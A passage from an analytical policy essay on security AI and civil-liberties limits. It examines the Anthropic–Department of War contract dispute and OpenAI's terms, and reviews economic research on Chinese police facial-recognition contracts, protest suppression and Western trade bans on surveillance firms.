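The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It keeps Claude out of the department's contracts and bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

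Anthropic told Reuters that the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though as a litigant it had reason to make the harm look large. In the California case, it had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by half or more. One partner had replaced Claude with a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had asked what the ban meant for them. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been in force while revenue grew.

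Trade associations told Lin that their members had to redesign products built with Claude without clear guidance on what the ban covered. After the appeal ruling, a legal analysis in Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. If cautious firms did so, the ban's effect would be wider than the designation requires.

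### What OpenAI and other developers agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to supply the department. It described three limits, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions about people. But the contract wording it published allowed all lawful purposes, and the clause on weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. As first published, the limits largely repeated existing rules, and the department could relax its own policy later. As further safeguards, OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involve its engineers with security clearances.

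Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, but many of OpenAI's users and employees had similar doubts. In early March OpenAI announced additional wording under which the department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the original announcement.

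If the final contract contains that wording, the department agreed to a limit with OpenAI that is close to the one it had excluded Anthropic over. The limit would cover purchased location records, on which the law is unsettled. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that is a by-product of other work, and OpenAI has not published the whole contract. Still, the concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that no supplier may add limits beyond those in the law. It fits better with Lin's view that the public quarrel mattered, or with the simpler explanation that officials needed a replacement quickly and had less bargaining power in March than in January.

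The best-known resignation was that of Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work and left over the agreement on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers signed anyway, and xAI also accepted the "all lawful uses" standard.

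Competition therefore weakened the position of the developer that refused. The dispute slightly offset this by drawing attention to OpenAI's terms, which the company tightened within days.

### Replacing Claude in the middle of a war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the ban. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was still using Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. Claude was also used in Maven Smart System. There is no public report that Claude refused a task or failed because of Anthropic's limits.

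Commanders relied on Claude in combat just after the department had called its maker a threat, which undermines the claim that Claude was an intolerable danger. The episode also supports the department's worry about dependence on a single supplier, because if Anthropic had tried to obstruct the campaign by refusing further help, the department would have had no equivalent ready.

The government's later conduct was also inconsistent. In April Anthropic offered its new model, Mythos, for defensive cyber security work, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA had started using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which was defending the designation in court at the time.

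Nobody seems to have published the cost of replacing Claude, and it is unclear how far the removal has gone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But in the California case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The 180-day deadline has passed without a public announcement that the removal is complete.

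The trade-off model gives a rough idea of what was at stake. Suppose the department could either keep Claude under limits that reduce its value by some share, or lose it and wait six months for an equally good model without limits. The wait would lose about 2.5% of the capability's total value at a discount rate of 0.05 and about 22% at a rate of 0.5. Someone who puts speed above all else would use the high rate, and so should have kept Claude unless the two forbidden uses were worth more than a fifth of its value. Officials who say they want neither use are unlikely to value them that highly.

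This calculation omits two points in the department's favour. The department could keep using Claude during the phase-out while it prepared alternatives, so the actual gap may be much shorter than six months. It also had future suppliers in mind. If it had accepted one company's terms, others might have asked for their own, and the combined restrictions could have limited it far more than giving up two uses it did not want.

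### A company's limit is not a democratic limit

Hegseth was right that nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The Dutch approval board, the FISA court and Congress all have a legal mandate to restrain the security services, and voters or judges can correct them. A company's limits come from its founders' values and its commercial interests, and its leaders can change those limits without asking the public, as Google's leaders did with its pledge on weapons. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

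A supplier's limit is also weak in practice. It restricts only the military's use of that supplier's product, so the department could turn to a competitor. Anthropic could not see whether the military was complying, whereas outside auditors review the FBI's searches of Section 702 data.

For these reasons the dispute is an imperfect test of whether civil-liberties limits make a capability last. The state rejected its supplier's limits and replaced the supplier, rather than limiting itself and winning a supplier's trust. Nobody has published the cost of the replacement. By setting conditions on the use of its product, Anthropic acted more like an ally that attaches conditions to the intelligence it shares, as Canada reportedly did over the boat strikes, than like a regulator.

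The legal standard the department preferred has its own weakness, because government lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is lawful, and courts may not review it for years. The telephone records programme ran for more than 13 years before a federal appeals court found it unlawful. A supplier bound by an "all lawful uses" clause would have had no contractual grounds to object during those years, even if its engineers had doubts.

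Legislation could have removed much of the conflict. If Congress had barred agencies from using AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data without a court order, the "all lawful uses" clause would have excluded that practice automatically. Anthropic's main argument for its surveillance limit would have lost most of its force. The department would have been following elected lawmakers instead of a supplier, and OpenAI, Google and xAI could not have gained business by accepting looser terms. The disagreement over autonomous weapons would have remained because it depends on how reliable the models are, a question that testing could do more to resolve than a contract.

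## China: security AI with few civil-liberties limits

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the government to court, but a Chinese firm would find that much harder. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 restricts what companies may do with people's data, but it lets state bodies process data without consent when their legal duties require it. No independent judge approves police surveillance, and no opposition party or free press can force a programme to close.

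### Police contracts as a source of training data

Developers of facial recognition software need many images of the same faces from different angles, and Chinese police hold far more such images than any company does. A firm that wins a police contract can work with those images. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether this access helps firms produce more software, including for private customers such as shops, in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022).

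The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. To measure output, they counted the new programs and major upgrades that firms have to register with a ministry. They used a neural network to sort the programs by likely customer.

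A contract also brings money and political connections, so to isolate the effect of data, the economists compared only firms that had won police contracts. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local government had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median area. Over three years, firms whose first contract was data-rich released about 1.9 more commercial programs than the other winners, a gain of 20% on their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more programs for government use, a gain of 52%. The two groups' output had not diverged before the contracts.

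The number of cameras is only a proxy for data, since nobody observed what footage each firm received. The firms with data-rich contracts were also older and had more capital, although the result held after controlling for these differences. The number of programs is also a poor measure of their quality.

### From protest to purchase

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three of the same data sources with a record of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, local police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition AI and about 0.4 standard deviations more cameras in the next quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits had desk jobs.

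It is harder to tell whether the software reduces protest, because police buy most of it where protest is common. The economists used the weather to get around this. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local weather, such as a thunderstorm, affects whether a protest also breaks out in a particular place. They estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce, then checked whether it produced less where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone did not. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no detectable difference.

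The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Censorship could also have inflated it, if officials in areas with more AI suppressed more news of protests. Beraja and colleagues respond that the pattern is similar for more and less sensitive events. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

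Firms gained from this demand too. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a firm released about ten more software programs, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firm was also three times as likely to begin exporting. MIT News contrasted these findings with the older view that governments that suppress rights also hold back innovation.

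A newer conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, uses a much larger set of 136,330 protests and locates cameras in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The paper argues that the software lets police identify organisers before a protest grows. The citywide result is a correlation, though it agrees with the earlier study. Camera density alone again had no reliable effect across a city. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, but some protests may have moved a few streets away.

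### Data and help without consent

Chinese police own the cameras, so nobody outside the state can cut off their access to the footage. The intelligence law lets the state compel firms to cooperate, but contracts seem to secure much of that cooperation. Beraja and colleagues found that data-rich contracts drew more bidders and lower bids, which suggests that firms wanted the data. Democracies also compel firms, as the United States does with communications providers under Section 702, but courts and legislatures set the limits.

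In the trade-off model, this means the yearly chance of losing access is low even without a constraint. If a government can compel firms, owns its data and faces no independent court, that chance could plausibly stay for decades below 0.067, the level at which the example constraint stopped being worthwhile. Compulsion and contracts can therefore replace legitimacy as a way to keep data and suppliers, at least in an autocracy. This is a serious objection to any claim that security AI cannot last without civil-liberties limits.

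China's government may also have some real public consent. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in cities with denser camera networks, and that satisfaction with the government was higher there. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* reports that residents felt safer where local governments spent more on cameras. This kind of support comes from results, whereas research on policing in democracies has concentrated on fair treatment as a source of support.

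However, survey answers from an autocracy may be unreliable. In experiments published in 2024, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. With a method that hid individual answers, support was between 50% and 70%. If cameras make people more careful about what they say, reported satisfaction could rise with the number of cameras even if nobody became happier.

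Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. Surveillance also did not prevent people in many Chinese cities from demonstrating against Covid lockdowns in November 2022. Within weeks, the government dropped most of the restrictions and switched off a national app that recorded people's travel. The economic damage and a highly infectious variant were also strong reasons to lift the restrictions, so it is unclear how much the protests influenced the decision.

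### Trade bans and lost markets

Chinese surveillance firms have faced restrictions abroad. In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying cameras made by Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest Chinese manufacturers, and the ban took effect a year later. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which stops American firms from selling them American technology without a licence. The Federal Register (2019) lists police bodies in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and eight companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

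Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the United States would not tolerate "the brutal suppression of ethnic minorities within China", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the department had used the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under its export controls. Rivalry probably played a part too. The announcement came days before trade talks with China, and, according to JD Supra, the United States had put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the same list that May.

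Allied governments acted later and mostly cited security. In November 2022 Britain told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's National Intelligence Law. In February 2023 Australia's defence minister promised to remove Chinese cameras from his department's sites after a senator's audit found more than 900 Chinese devices across the government. Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business in June 2025.

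The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve electronic devices before anyone can sell them, has gone furthest. In 2022 it banned new models from several Chinese manufacturers, and in June 2026 it extended the ban to more of their equipment (AsiaOne, *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*, 2026), including older Hikvision products (Mullick, *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports*, 2026). In October it blocked two devices because they contained Chinese surveillance chips, and its chairman called such products potential spyware (Smalley, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, 2026). On 2 December, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that Hikvision had since confirmed it would stop supplying cameras to the American market.

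| Measure | Official reason | Other likely motives |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on federal purchases, 2018 law | Security | Rivalry with China |
| US Entity List, October 2019 | Human rights in Xinjiang | Trade dispute, technological rivalry |
| British rule for sensitive sites, 2022 | Security | Some members of parliament had also cited Xinjiang |
| Australian removals, 2023 | Security | Concern about Xinjiang |
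| Canadian closure order, 2025 | Security | None stated |
| FCC bans, 2022 and 2026 | Security | Technological rivalry |

Human rights were the official reason only for the Entity List measure, and the measures that finally pushed Hikvision out of the United States were about security. But fear of espionage is partly fear of a state without legal limits. The British rule singled out firms that the intelligence law could compel to help Beijing, so the power that secures their cooperation at home also loses them customers abroad. A strong and independent court might have reassured some of those customers, but it probably would not have satisfied Washington, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips for military reasons.

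The costs came slowly and look moderate so far. Hikvision's annual revenue grew by about 40% between 2019 and 2021, after the Entity List decision. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale in December 2021, when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it over Xinjiang, but completed the sale before the end of the month. In October 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* still described Hikvision as the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment. Dahua, which the American, British and Australian governments have sanctioned, offers Chinese police an alarm that goes off when someone unfurls a banner, according to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*.

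China still had many foreign buyers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers surveillance AI deals among the 100 largest economies from 2008 to 2021. China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57. About half of China's deals were with mature democracies. The data come from public announcements and end two years after the Entity List decision, so they don't measure how many customers the later bans drove away.

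### What fear does to the data

Supporters of civil-liberties limits often argue that coercion makes information less reliable. Enow writes that Chinese researchers censor themselves and that false alarms from China's Covid apps trapped millions of people in lockdowns, but gives no data for either claim. Enow also writes that China increasingly struggles to match Western frontier models. Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, but a shortage of advanced chips could explain that gap without self-censorship.

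A better-documented case comes from Zhengzhou, where in June 2022 officials turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 people red, which stopped them from travelling, although they posed no health risk. Most were customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits, and many had planned to protest. Local authorities punished five officials after a public outcry. Officials who face no outside check can falsify a database for their own purposes, and every system that relies on it will then use the false data. An independent audit might have caught this sooner, but one case does not show how common such tampering is.

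Large data collections also attract thieves. In the summer of 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. Democracies lose data too, so the leak is better evidence of the danger of holding so much data in one place than of a weakness specific to autocracies.

People hiding what they think may affect facial recognition less than other security AI. A camera records people's faces whether or not they trust the government. Software that looks for dissent in messages or surveys depends on people expressing their views, which they do less when they are afraid. No study seems to have measured how much worse such software performs in China as a result.

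### How far the comparison carries over

These studies compare Chinese areas and firms that had more data or more AI with others that had less, all under the same government. None compares China with and without civil-liberties limits, and China also subsidises its AI firms heavily. The results therefore show what access to police data can do for firms, but not how much of China's progress came from the lack of limits.

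The findings about data carry over best to democracies. The extra software that firms released after data-rich contracts roughly indicates how much a democracy gives up if privacy rules keep police footage from developers. The estimate compares police contracts with more and less data, so the loss from having none could be larger. A democracy can get some of this benefit without copying Chinese policing by giving firms government data under legal conditions. Beraja and colleagues mention satellite images and health records as other areas where governments hold much of the useful data.

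The findings about protest apply poorly to democracies, where citizens have a right to demonstrate and a drop in protest is a loss, even though China's government counts it as a success. A democracy's security service would have to show that similar tools stop terrorists or spies, which the Chinese studies do not test.

The durability of China's programmes would be the hardest feature to copy. An American or European service that dropped its limits would still face courts that can strike down a programme, reporters who can expose it and voters who can remove its defenders. It would be as intrusive as China's services but much more likely to lose access. It would also have more to lose abroad, because American and European services rely on partners who share intelligence by choice, while China's only formal defence ally is North Korea.

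This reasoning assumes that the institutions that can withdraw support stay strong. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and that the quality of their elections declined at the same time. Mature democracies that bought the same technology showed no such decline. The imports may have been a result of the decline rather than a cause. But if surveillance does help a government weaken its courts and opposition, it becomes harder to end, and the government is less likely to lose access to it even without limits on its use.
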